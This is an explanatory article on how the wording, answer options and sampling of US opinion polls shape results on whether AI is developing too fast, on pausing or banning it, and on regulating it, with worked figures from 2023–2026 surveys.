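# Survey questions on slowing AI development and on international AI regulation: how wording shapes the answers and what the answers show

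## What is a poll question on AI policy made of, and what would make it valid?

In opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) policy, pollsters often ask whether AI is developing too fast, whether its development should slow down, pause or stop, and whether countries should agree on common rules for it. The public usually sees a result as one percentage, such as the 64% of US adults who called the pace too fast in AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). That percentage depends on what people think, but also on how the question is worded, which answers are offered and how the pollster found the respondents.

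Survey institutes such as Pew Research Center (2026) run some of these polls and repeat the same questions over years. News organisations run others, such as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). AP-NORC is a joint centre of the Associated Press, a news agency, and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. Academics also publish a great many. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), an overview for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), drew on a database of 189 public opinion surveys from 2014 to 2023, 174 of them from academic publications. Advocacy groups ask many of the detailed policy questions. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that had grown to 45 surveys by January 2024, warns that several sponsors might have an agenda, and that some might decide whether to release a survey after seeing its results.

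Journalists and advocacy groups then use the figures in policy debate. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), the Associated Press story on the September poll, reports the 64% alongside calls from the heads of AI companies for a slowdown and President Trump's objection that slowing down would benefit China. Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, opened its survey summary with the finding that just under two-thirds of adults support an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe. Demand Progress (2025), another advocacy group, asked Democratic voters how they would react if their own member of Congress backed a bill to stop states from regulating AI, a question whose answers are mainly useful for lobbying that member.

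### The parts of an item

Survey researchers call a question and its answer options an item. The item in the table comes from *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, a results page from Verasight, a US polling firm that interviewed 1,509 adults in July and August 2025.

| Part | Wording in the item |
|---|---|
| Preamble (information or arguments before the question itself) | "Some experts have proposed" |
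| Thing under judgement | "AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks" |
| Proposed action | "a temporary pause on developing" them, "until stronger regulations are in place" |
| Actor | none |
| Question | "Do you support or oppose this idea?" |
| Answer options | strongly favor, somewhat favor, not sure, somewhat oppose, strongly oppose |

Of the respondents, 36% strongly favoured the idea and 31% somewhat favoured it. Verasight added the two and reported that 67% of Americans favoured a temporary pause on developing "more powerful AI systems". This headline omits the experts and the condition about regulations. It also changes what is being paused, because a system can be more powerful than today's without outperforming humans at most tasks. The question also leaves out who would bring about the pause, so the 67% may include people who pictured an act of Congress, an agreement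 among companies, or a treaty that binds China.

Poll questions vary widely in how many of these parts they have. When YouGov (2026) asked US citizens in the spring of 2026 whether they wanted more or less regulation of AI, the question had no preamble, no actor and no specific measure; 48% wanted much more regulation, 27% somewhat more, and 11% were not sure. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group that favours caution, included a much more detailed item on shared international safety standards in its *AI Toplines* (2026). The item names the United States as the actor, compares the standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, and gives a case for and a case against, with about a hundred words before the question. A long item like this settles more of the meaning than a short one, which leaves respondents to fill it in, but it also supplies considerations that many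 of them would not have thought of.

### How a respondent gets to an answer

The standard account of how people answer attitude questions comes from *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988). It divides the process into four stages, and wording can affect the answer at each one.

Respondents first have to work out what the question means. For the pause item, they must decide whether "AI systems that can outperform humans" already exist and what a pause would stop. They also guess what the asker has in mind, and the mention of experts is a hint that there is something to worry about.

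Next the respondent recalls considerations. Tourangeau and Rasinski compared this stage to drawing a sample from memory that over-represents whatever comes to mind most easily. Somebody who read about layoffs that morning will think of jobs. The preamble adds to the sample, and people who know and care little about an issue may recall almost nothing else, so their answers depend mostly on how credible they find the "some experts" it mentions.

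The respondent then weighs these considerations and judges the proposal against some standard, which earlier questions can set. In a well-known American example, fewer people supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they had just answered a question about a serious defect in the baby. In the same way, a temporary pause might look mild after a question about a permanent ban, or drastic after one about voluntary testing.

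Finally, the respondent chooses the listed answer closest to their judgement, and may adjust it to agree with earlier answers or to make a good impression. Someone who faintly likes the idea of a pause can pick "somewhat favor" or "not sure". If the pollster leaves out "not sure", the same person will probably pick "somewhat favor" and count as a supporter. Two problems discussed in later sections arise partly at this stage: acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, and pseudo-opinions, answers from people who had no view before being asked.

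In *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, Tourangeau (2018) judged that after thirty years the model still produced useful research but did not adequately cover motivation and social setting. Many respondents want to finish the questionnaire, so they go through the stages carelessly, or skip some, and settle for an answer that is good enough.

### Testing the effect of wording

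Researchers measure the effect of wording with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of a questionnaire and compare the answers. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large difference in their answers must come from the versions. Comparing two separate polls is a poorer test, since the polls also differ in date, sample and pollster.

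Tourangeau and Rasinski reported an experiment of this kind on the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before Congress. One version of the questionnaire put a block of questions about inflation directly before the question on the bill, another scattered the same questions through the questionnaire, and a third put neutral questions before it. Support for the bill was 27.5% after the block, 12.5% after the neutral questions and 8.8% with the scattered questions. Respondents had apparently taken the bill for an anti-inflation measure because they had just been asked about inflation. In a repeat with a different unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue was.

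AI is far better known than that bill. Still, many people may find "shared safety standards" or a pause "until stronger regulations are in place" nearly as vague as the bill, and the experiment suggests that the surrounding text influences answers most when a proposal is vague. If two wordings produce results 15 points apart, a split-ballot experiment cannot show which of them, if either, is the better measure.

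### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a measure gives the same result when nothing real has changed. One way to check it is to ask the same people the same question twice. For Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 US adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, then correlated each person's two answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the earlier answers predict the later ones perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that they don't help predict them. The correlation for the expected impact of AI on the country was 0.64, so the earlier answers account for about 41% of the variation in the later ones (0.64 squared). Over the same months, the share of the public expecting a negative impact barely moved, from 41.9% to 39.5%. A percentage can therefore stay steady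 while many people change their answers.

People can change their minds in four months, so these correlations reflect both unreliable answers and real changes of opinion. The lowest correlation, 0.55, was for building data centres in the respondent's area. Opposition to that rose from 48.9% to 60.6% between the two interviews, so some of the switching was probably genuine.

Validity is how far a measure captures what its users say it measures. Researchers distinguish several kinds:

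- Face validity means only that the item looks right. YouGov's question about more or less regulation has it, since anyone can see that the subject is regulation.
- Content validity concerns coverage. Governments could slow AI through safety tests before release, licences or limits on data centres, and the Verasight item mentions only a halt. As a measure of support for a pause it may do well; as a measure of support for slowing AI in general it leaves most of the subject out.
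- Construct validity applies to things that nobody can observe directly, which researchers call constructs. A wish for slower AI development is one. If a pause item measures that wish, people who favour the pause should also tend to say that AI is moving too fast, and their answers should not swing with the prestige of whoever the preamble mentions. An item whose answers do swing is partly a measure of trust in experts.
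- Criterion validity is how well an answer predicts something outside the survey. For a pause item the natural criterion would be a vote for a candidate who promises one.

Dreksler and colleagues caution against assuming that support for an AI policy is a good indicator of political behaviour. They cite a study by Horowitz and colleagues in which people were less willing to use various autonomous AI applications themselves than to support policies allowing them. That study still compares one survey answer with another, and people's actual use could differ from what they said.

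A poll question can be reliable without being valid. If a question about pausing AI development has a one-sided preamble, it might produce the same percentage every month for a year and misstate public support for a pause by the same amount each time.

### Samples, weights and the margin of error

In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of being selected. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 members of a panel that NORC recruits in this way. YouGov (2026) selects respondents for its polls with The Economist from an opt-in panel, which is a pool of volunteers. Verasight combines the two approaches, recruiting through random postal addresses and random text messages but also through online targeting. Among the 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had information on sampling, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some quota or adjustment, and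 43% used online samples with neither.

Opt-in panels also attract some people who click through without reading. Kennedy and colleagues, cited by Dreksler and colleagues, estimated that 4 to 7% of opt-in respondents gave bogus answers, and that those answers leaned towards the positive option. When that option is "favor", they add to the apparent support.

Pollsters try to correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. If graduates make up half the sample but 35% of adults, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person and each non-graduate as 1.3. AP-NORC (2026) weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting corrects only for the traits the pollster includes. People who volunteer for online surveys may well be more at ease with technology than others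 of the same age, schooling and politics, which could affect the results of a poll about AI.

The margin of sampling error tells a reader how far a result may be off because the pollster interviewed a sample instead of everyone. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gave some answer, the usual formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at one half and n at 1,000, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. If pollsters drew many such samples and put this margin around each result, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true figure. Weighting makes the margin larger. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey had 1,320 respondents, for which the formula gives 2.7 points. But the center reported a design effect (the factor by which weighting and sampling design increase the variance) of 1.67, and multiplying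 2.7 by the square root of 1.67 gives its published margin of about 3.5. The formula also assumes random selection. A margin for an opt-in panel therefore depends on the further assumption that the weights correct for whatever makes volunteers different from the wider population.

The margin of sampling error does not include the effects of question wording. Fox News says in a note to its AI poll that question wording and order can affect results in addition to sampling error. A larger sample does not reduce these effects. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause, enough for the formula to give a margin below one point. All of them first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for such a pause, and why. If that preamble raised support by ten points, it would have raised it by about as much in a sample of 500.

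### What is harder about AI

All of this applies to polls on any subject, but Dreksler and colleagues add some difficulties particular to AI. The most obvious is that "AI" can mean a chatbot, face recognition, a driverless car or a system that does not exist yet, and most of the questions in their database ask about AI in general. The choice of word does not always change the answers. In a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, people asked which applications used the technology answered much the same whether the question said "AI", "robots" or both. But people who agree on which applications count as AI may still disagree about what a pause would cover.

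What people think of as AI also changes with the technology. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT, to 52% by the following summer, and it stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026. This steady period is harder to interpret than the rise, because a respondent in 2023 was probably thinking of a chatbot, while one in 2026 may be thinking of AI agents at work or a nearby data centre. The same 52% therefore need not reflect the same attitude. Pew also changed its term for AI after the 2021 survey, which had used a longer phrase about AI computer programs.

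A pollster can define AI for respondents. Quinnipiac University (2026) tells respondents that AI lets computers do things people typically do, such as creating text and images and making decisions. The definition makes answers easier to compare from year to year, but it also steers people towards those uses and away from others, such as weapons.

Older fields of survey research deal with such problems by testing their measures over decades. According to Dreksler and colleagues, most measures in general AI polling have had little testing for reliability or validity. In their database, 65% of the surveys used single-item measures, which measure an attitude with one question instead of combining several, and only 11% of the questions offered a "don't know" answer.

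## Is calling AI too fast the same as wanting it slowed, paused or banned?

Pollsters usually ask about the pace of AI in one short question with three or four possible answers. A respondent who picks "too fast" is judging the pace, and may or may not want anyone to slow, pause, stop or ban AI.

"Too fast" is also an imprecise judgement, because it compares AI's speed with that of something else, and respondents usually have to decide what. In October 2026, Ortutay and Sanders reported on company heads who called for a slowdown and wanted government regulation to catch up. They thought AI was too fast relative to lawmaking, so Congress could in principle help by legislating sooner. The same story quotes a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to run day and night on his local interstate. Someone with his worry might want a rule that every truck needs a human driver, or help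 for people who lose their jobs, but have no view on whether an AI laboratory should train a larger model.

Some evidence suggests that people can call AI development too fast without being hostile to it. In the AP-NORC survey of September 2026, 64% called the pace too fast, and about half of adults said it was extremely or very important for the US government to promote technological innovation. These shares add up to about 114%, so at least about 14% of adults must have given both answers. In a May poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026), 71% said AI was moving too fast but only 51% were pessimistic about its long-term impact on society, so at least 20% thought it too fast without being pessimistic. The real shares are probably higher than these minimums.

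### How pollsters asked about pace in 2026

At least five national US polls asked people to judge the pace of AI between January and September 2026. Fox News (2026) interviewed registered voters. Pew Research Center published its result in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a chart from its report *Americans and AI 2026*. The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked about pace again three weeks after the May poll, using a different question. The last column of the table excludes everyone who gave no view.

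| Poll | Sample | What respondents judged | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | the use of AI in the United States | 60% | 30% | 6% | not reported | 63% |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | "AI is advancing …" | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71% | 27% | 2% | not offered | 71% |
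| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | the development of AI technology in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported | 65% |

All five found a majority for "too fast", however the answers are counted. That is about as firm a result as single questions can give, since the pollsters recruited people differently and used different words. But they did not all ask about the same thing. Fox asked about the use of AI, and a voter tired of customer service chatbots could call that too fast without thinking about AI laboratories. Fox also left out people who are not registered to vote, who made up 26% of the sample in the second YouGov poll.

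People may be more likely to say AI is moving too slowly when the question mentions the United States. In the Fox and AP-NORC polls, which both specified the United States, 6% and 8% said AI was too slow. In the three polls that named no country, 1% or 2% did. Mentioning the United States may remind people of China and the possibility of falling behind. This is a guess, since the polls differ in other ways too, but a pollster could test it cheaply by adding "in the United States" to the question for half of a sample.

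Some questions about pace ask only how it compares with what people expected. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected. People can be surprised by the pace and still pleased with it, so this result doesn't belong in the table, though it could easily be misreported as a judgement that AI is developing too fast.

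### The effect of a "not sure" answer

Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% look like the same result. But 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", whereas the three answers that AP-NORC published add up to 99%, which leaves almost nobody outside them. One way to compare the polls is to count only the people who gave a view:

Pew: 63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

AP-NORC: 64 / (64 + 27 + 8) = 65%

The difference is now ten points instead of one. This way of counting assumes that people who were not sure would have split like everyone else if they had been made to choose.

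The two Economist/YouGov polls give some reason to doubt that. Only the later one had a "don't know" answer, and 12% chose it. Compared with the earlier poll, "too fast" fell six points, "right pace" five and "too slow" one, a total of 12 points. If nothing else changed between the polls, people without a view split about evenly between "too fast" and "right pace" in the earlier one, while the rest chose "too fast" by about three to one. Dividing Pew's 16% the same way gives roughly 71% too fast, 26% about right and 3% too slow, almost exactly what YouGov found in May.

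This is still a comparison of two polls, not a split-ballot experiment. YouGov (2026) called the May item "a similar question" when it put the results side by side, but the later wording, "too quickly or too slowly", mentions both complaints, while the satisfied answer appears only in the list of options. Each poll also had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so the margin on the difference between them is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The six-point drop barely exceeds that, so the even division among the undecided is a rough estimate.

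### What could explain the lower AP-NORC figure

The share of respondents answering "too fast" is seven to ten points lower in AP-NORC's poll than in Pew's, depending on how one treats Pew's undecided respondents. The polls were seven months apart, so the obvious explanation is that people changed their minds.

Opinion seems to have moved mostly towards more concern about AI during 2026. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had cooled towards AI after two years of improving attitudes. In September YouGov published an article titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If worry was growing, AP-NORC's later poll should have had the higher figure.

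YouGov (2026) reported that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans in its May poll said AI was moving too fast. In AP-NORC's poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, almost the same for Democrats but 14 points lower for Republicans. Republicans may really have changed their view in the months when President Trump was arguing against a slowdown. YouGov's September poll is consistent with this, since 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But the words "in the U.S." may also make people think of competition with China, which may matter more to Republicans. Both explanations predict the same pattern, so we can't tell from these polls which is right.

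Other differences could add to the gap or hide part of it. AP-NORC conducted some interviews by telephone, where people hear the answer options instead of reading them. The two questionnaires also had different questions before the one on pace. A split-ballot experiment with the Pew and AP-NORC items would show the effect of the wording. To find out whether opinion has changed, AP-NORC would have to repeat its item with the same answer options.

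### What slowing, pausing, stopping and banning leave open

Questions about action can also vary in which systems they cover, who would act, for how long and by what means. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked the same adults about two actions. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. The gap of about ten points may reflect a preference for the milder action. It may also reflect the word "regulated", since the first option combines slow development with regulation, which is popular in its own right.

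Slowing is the vaguest of the four, because there is no agreement on how much slower AI should move or what it should be slower than. Suppose companies would reach some level of capability in two years, but a new law makes it three. The law has slowed AI compared with what would have happened without it. But AI might still improve more in those three years than in the previous three, which would not satisfy a respondent who wanted it to move more slowly than it does today. Slowing also has no natural end, and could last until a particular law is in place or for decades.

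People may also want AI slowed but dislike a particular way of doing it, such as limiting new data centres. In the second Economist/YouGov poll, 48% said that building data centres was bad for the country, 22% said it was good, and the rest said neither or didn't know. In the same sample, 65% said AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 17% gave that answer without calling data centres bad. They might still support limiting data centres to slow AI, but their answer on pace doesn't show whether they would.

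Some pollsters ask about care instead of speed. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach, to manage risks, over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The headline uses the word "slow", but a company can be careful without slowing AI much. Testing a model thoroughly before release, for example, might delay it by weeks and barely change the overall rate of progress. When Fox asked about pace directly a month later, 6 in 10 chose "too quickly".

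A pause is supposed to end, but survey questions define the end differently. Some pollsters have asked about a six-month pause without specifying what should happen during those months. Others tie the end to a condition. The pause in Verasight's question lasts until "stronger regulations are in place", and the one in the Future of Life Institute's lasts until safety is proven. A legislature could meet Verasight's condition with one act. The Future of Life Institute's is much harder to meet, because nobody has agreed what would count as proof or who would judge it. If safety is never proven, the pause is effectively a ban. Two people can therefore support the same pause while one expects a short delay and the other hopes for a permanent halt.

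"Stop" could mean a temporary halt or one intended to be permanent, and it doesn't specify whether existing products would remain available. A company that stops developing AI could go on selling its current chatbot for years.

A ban has no stated end, but it can be very narrow, in which case what respondents are agreeing to depends mostly on how the question describes the banned system. People disagree, for example, about whether "smarter-than-human AI" already exists. In the second Economist/YouGov poll, 17% said AI was already better than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same, and 43% said it was worse. For the 17%, a ban on smarter-than-human AI might take away a product they use, while most of the others would see it as forbidding something that does not exist. The question also needs to specify whether the ban covers research, sale or use, and few short questions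 do.

All four words also leave open who would act. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, the top three answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and the companies that develop AI came fourth. A person who trusts a scientific body to order a pause may not trust Congress to do so. Someone who supports "a ban" with an international body in mind may think a ban by one country useless.

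### Three answers from one sample in 2023

The best source on how thinking AI is moving too fast relates to wanting it slowed, paused or banned is a survey that asked the same people several of these questions. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) describes one such survey, the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, run by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation in New York. The answers are from 2023, so they are useful for comparing responses to different questions, not for measuring opinion now.

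The researchers ran the main AIMS survey in 2021 and again in April and May 2023. The political debate about AI that spring prompted them to add a one-time supplement with new questions, which 1,099 US adults answered between May and July. They recruited respondents from Ipsos iSay, Dynata, Disqo and other commercial panels, and excluded anyone who had taken an earlier AIMS survey. They balanced the sample by age, gender, race and ethnicity, income and education, then weighted the results. They removed people who failed an attention check halfway through. They also registered their plans in advance and had forecasters predict the results, to see which were surprising.

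The questionnaire had 111 questions. Respondents read a definition of "robots/AIs" at the start and again on every page where the term came up. It included problem-solving software and robots, but also digital copies of human brains, whether or not such things exist yet. That is much wider than what most people would think of when Pew or AP-NORC asks them about AI. For statements about AI, respondents could choose one of six answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no midpoint, or select "no opinion".

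In this sample, 49% said that AI was developing too fast, but 71% supported regulation that slows AI down and 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. If all three percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 22% supported the regulation without saying that AI was developing too fast, and at least 14% supported the ban without saying so.

A gap of 22 points is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error on a difference between two answers from the same people depends on how many gave both, but for a simple random sample of this size it is at most about 5 points. Weighting would not raise it to anywhere near 22.

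People without a view could explain some of the gap between 49% and 71%. If 16% had been unsure about the pace, as in Pew's 2026 survey, "too fast" would be 49 out of 84, or 58% of those with a view, which is still 13 points short of 71%. Leaving out people with no opinion could also have raised the 71% figure. If 60% of a sample agree with a statement and 15% have no opinion, excluding the 15% raises agreement to 71%. Together these two adjustments could close most of the gap, but only if both were large.

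The answer options probably contribute. A question about pace gives mildly uneasy people a middle answer, such as "about right". A six-point agreement scale has no midpoint, and anyone who ticks "somewhat agree" counts as a supporter, as does someone who strongly agrees. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, may also contribute, and the AIMS supplement has reversed items that allow a check on it.

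Another explanation is that respondents were answering a question about regulation. "Regulation that slows AI" combines a policy with its effect, and a person who wants rules for AI may accept slower development to get them. Regulation was popular enough in 2026 for this to be plausible. Three-quarters of the citizens in YouGov's spring poll wanted more of it, a larger share than said AI was moving too fast in any of the polls in the table. This may explain much of the 71%, but it doesn't explain the support for a ban.

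Support for a ban on smarter-than-human AI is easier to reconcile with contentment about the pace, because someone can be happy with the chatbots of 2023 and how fast they improve, and still not want anyone to build a machine smarter than people. Fear of extinction explains only part of this support. In the same sample, 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, so at least 15% supported the ban without agreeing to that. Anthis and colleagues also found 69% support in 2023 for banning sentient AI, meaning AI that can have good and bad experiences. In the main survey that spring, 19% thought that some existing AI was already sentient and 39% were not sure, so respondents again differed widely on what the ban would cover.

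The 22-point gap most likely reflects both the answer format and the appeal of regulation, but the AIMS data cannot show how much each contributes. An experiment could test this by asking one random group to agree or disagree that AI is developing too fast, and another to choose between slower, unchanged and faster development, with no mention of regulation. If the gap disappeared once both questions had the same format, most of it would have come from the format.

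### Slowing and stopping as separate answers

In September 2026, CBS News offered slowing and stopping as separate answers and reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Some people who fear serious harm from AI therefore do not want its development stopped, at least when they are offered a milder answer.

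Differences in the questions help explain why other surveys found majorities for a pause or a ban. The AIMS ban covered only smarter-than-human systems, and a country could ban those while letting other development continue. Also, respondents who have to choose between slowing and stopping pick the one they prefer, while those asked about a single proposal only have to find it acceptable.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that out of 100 people, 20 most want AI development to stop, 50 want it to slow down and 30 want it to continue as it is. In a poll with all three answers, 20% would choose stopping. Now suppose that 35 of the 50 who prefer slowing would accept a stop if slowing weren't an option. In a poll where people could only support or oppose stopping, 55% would support it, even though their opinions were the same.

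## Does support for a pause change when the question gives reasons or names its supporters?

In spring 2023, pollsters repeatedly asked Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and the text before the question varied. The Future of Life Institute had proposed such a pause in an open letter that March. YouGov (2023) first asked about it on 3 April, in the poll of 20,810 adults. The preamble cited the technology leaders who had signed the letter and their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% supported a pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were not sure.

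This preamble is one-sided because respondents learn who favours the proposal and why, but nothing about the case against it. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran an experiment within days to measure the preamble's effect.

### Three wordings in one poll

Between 7 and 11 April, YouGov interviewed 1,000 adult citizens and randomly gave each one of three versions of a question. All three versions asked whether people were for or against a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development". The first asked only this, and the second began with the original preamble. The third added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research that could bring "enormous social and economic benefits".

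Support for a pause was 57% when the question gave no argument, 61% when it gave the supporters' case and 60% when it gave both sides. Opposition was 22%, 19% and 20% respectively. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tried.

AI Impacts and *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) instead give 58% and 23% for the version of the experiment with no argument. Rounding is the most likely reason for the difference. For example, if 29.6% strongly supported the pause and 27.5% somewhat supported it, the total would be 57.1%, but the rounded figures of 30% and 28% would add up to 58%. A one-point difference doesn't affect what follows.

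About 333 people answered each version, which is few for this purpose. The margin of error on the difference between the first two versions is

1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39/333 + 0.57 × 0.43/333) = 0.075

or 7.5 percentage points. The preamble raised support by 4 points in this sample, so the 95% interval for its effect runs from −3.5 to +11.5 points. Weighting makes the interval wider. YouGov's *Views on AI* (2023), a similar poll from June, had weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.627. By a common approximation, that means a design effect of 1 + 0.627², or 1.39. If the April weights varied as much, the interval was about −5 to +13 points.

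"Little effect" is therefore consistent with the preamble doing nothing or adding ten points. The experiment makes an effect of 20 points very unlikely, but it could easily have missed a smaller one that would still change a headline. With groups of this size, the true effect has to be about 11 points for a poll to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To have the same chance of detecting a 4-point effect, YouGov would have needed roughly 2,400 people per version. Its first poll had 20,810 respondents, and dividing them among the three wordings would have put the margin of error on each difference below two points before weighting.

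The effect of adding the critics' case is just as uncertain. Support was one point lower among respondents who read both sides than among those who read only the supporters' case, with a margin of error of more than 7 points.

YouGov's preamble also identified supporters of a pause (more than 1,000 "technology leaders") and gave a reason for one ("profound risks"). Either could affect answers on its own, but YouGov's design shows only their combined effect. An experiment could separate them by telling one group about the supporters, one about the reason, one about both and one about neither.

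### What respondents had answered just before

Respondents in the no-argument group may already have had the risks of AI in mind. Before the pause question, everyone in the April experiment had answered a series of questions about the end of the human race, including how likely AI was to cause it. The experiment therefore measured the preamble's effect on people who had just been thinking about extinction, and the effect might have been larger in a questionnaire without those questions. Some respondents had probably also heard about the letter in the news, so the preamble may have told them little new.

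YouGov had ordered the questions this way because it was concerned about a different order effect. In the first poll, the question about extinction came directly after the pause question, which mentioned "profound risks" and might have made people more worried. In that poll, 19% of respondents were very concerned that AI could end the human race and 27% were somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. In the second poll, YouGov asked about extinction first. It began with the chance of humanity ending from any cause, then asked about AI alongside eight other threats, and did not ask people who thought extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were. The total was again 46%, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

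The match is weak evidence that order had no effect, because YouGov changed several things at once between two separate polls, and the changes could have cancelled out. Dropping the "profound risks" should lower concern, if it has any effect, while several questions about the end of humanity could well raise it. The other answers did change. According to AI Impacts, the share who were not concerned rose from 40% to 47%, so fewer people had no view. In November 2023, YouGov asked 1,989 adults the question, and 43% were very or somewhat concerned.

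The April poll also shows more clearly how mentioning something can change an answer. YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same questionnaire, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. Logically, nobody should be more concerned about extinction from one cause than about extinction from any cause. YouGov described this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. Naming a cause gives people something definite to be concerned about, much as a preamble does.

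### The same wording with a different result

One of the three April versions repeated the first poll's wording exactly, yet support was 61% instead of 69%. The margin of error on that difference is about 6 points, allowing for weighting, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Support on the bare question was 57%, 12 points lower than in the first poll. The experiment's best estimate is that the preamble accounts for only four of those points, and the other eight are the drop between the two polls when the wording was identical.

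YouGov noted that it ran the first poll shortly after the letter came out, and support may have fallen as the news aged or as critics replied. The second poll also excluded noncitizen residents. The extinction questions may have lowered support too, because people who had just considered nuclear war and pandemics may have found AI less alarming by comparison, although one would expect such questions to raise support for a pause.

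In June, YouGov asked 2,000 citizens about a pause without giving reasons or naming supporters, and 56% supported it while 20% opposed it. The 56% is close to the 57% from April and has a much smaller margin of error, 2.6 points. It is not quite neutral either, because directly before the pause question, the questionnaire listed a statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

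### A version with less support

Elsey and Moss asked about the pause on 14 April 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a think tank. To reduce any pressure to agree, they said only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, added that other technology leaders disagreed, and offered a neutral answer. They found that 51% of respondents supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. Anthis and colleagues also repeated this question in the AIMS supplement.

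| Poll (2023) | Sample | Text before the question | Support | Oppose | Neutral or not sure | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | 20,810 adults | supporters' case | 69% | 13% | 18% | 84% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | about 333 citizens | none | 57% | 22% | 21% | 72% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | about 333 citizens | supporters' case | 61% | 19% | 20% | 76% |
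| YouGov, 7–11 April | about 333 citizens | both sides | 60% | 20% | 20% | 75% |
| Elsey and Moss, 14 April | 2,444 adults | both sides, "some" leaders | 51% | 25% | 24% | 67% |
| YouGov, 1–5 June | 2,000 citizens | none | 56% | 20% | 23% | 74% |

Elsey and Moss suggested that their more neutral framing might explain the lower support. Support was nine points higher, at 60%, in the closest YouGov version, which presented both sides. At least four differences between the two could have contributed to that gap.

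The change from "more than 1,000" leaders to "some" probably had little effect on support. YouGov's no-argument group read nothing about leaders, and 57% of them still supported a pause.

The counterargument is a more likely explanation. YouGov's third version also had one, but it came from unnamed "critics" replying to 1,000 technology leaders. Elsey and Moss's respondents read that technology leaders disagreed with one another, which could cancel the endorsement's effect entirely. But that should only return support to about the level of the bare question, which is still five or six points above 51%.

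A neutral option can attract people who would otherwise lean one way. But 24% chose "neutral" or "don't know" in Elsey and Moss's poll, and 20% said they were not sure in YouGov's, which had no neutral option. Most people who chose "neutral" might therefore have told YouGov they were not sure. Among people who took a side, support was 67% in Elsey and Moss's poll and 75% in YouGov's. The neutral option could explain this gap if it drew lukewarm supporters more than lukewarm opponents.

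The sample may also have affected the result. Elsey and Moss recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people small amounts to take part in studies. They then used a statistical model to estimate how support varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, and applied the results to the make-up of the US population. This corrects for differences in those traits, but if Prolific users like technology more than other people with the same traits, it can't correct for that. In their survey, 48% expected AI to do more good than harm. In a telephone poll by Monmouth University that January, only 9% did, though the poll offered fewer answer options and described AI as "computers that can think for themselves". People who expected more good were especially likely to oppose a pause, so a sample friendly to AI would lower the measured support for one.

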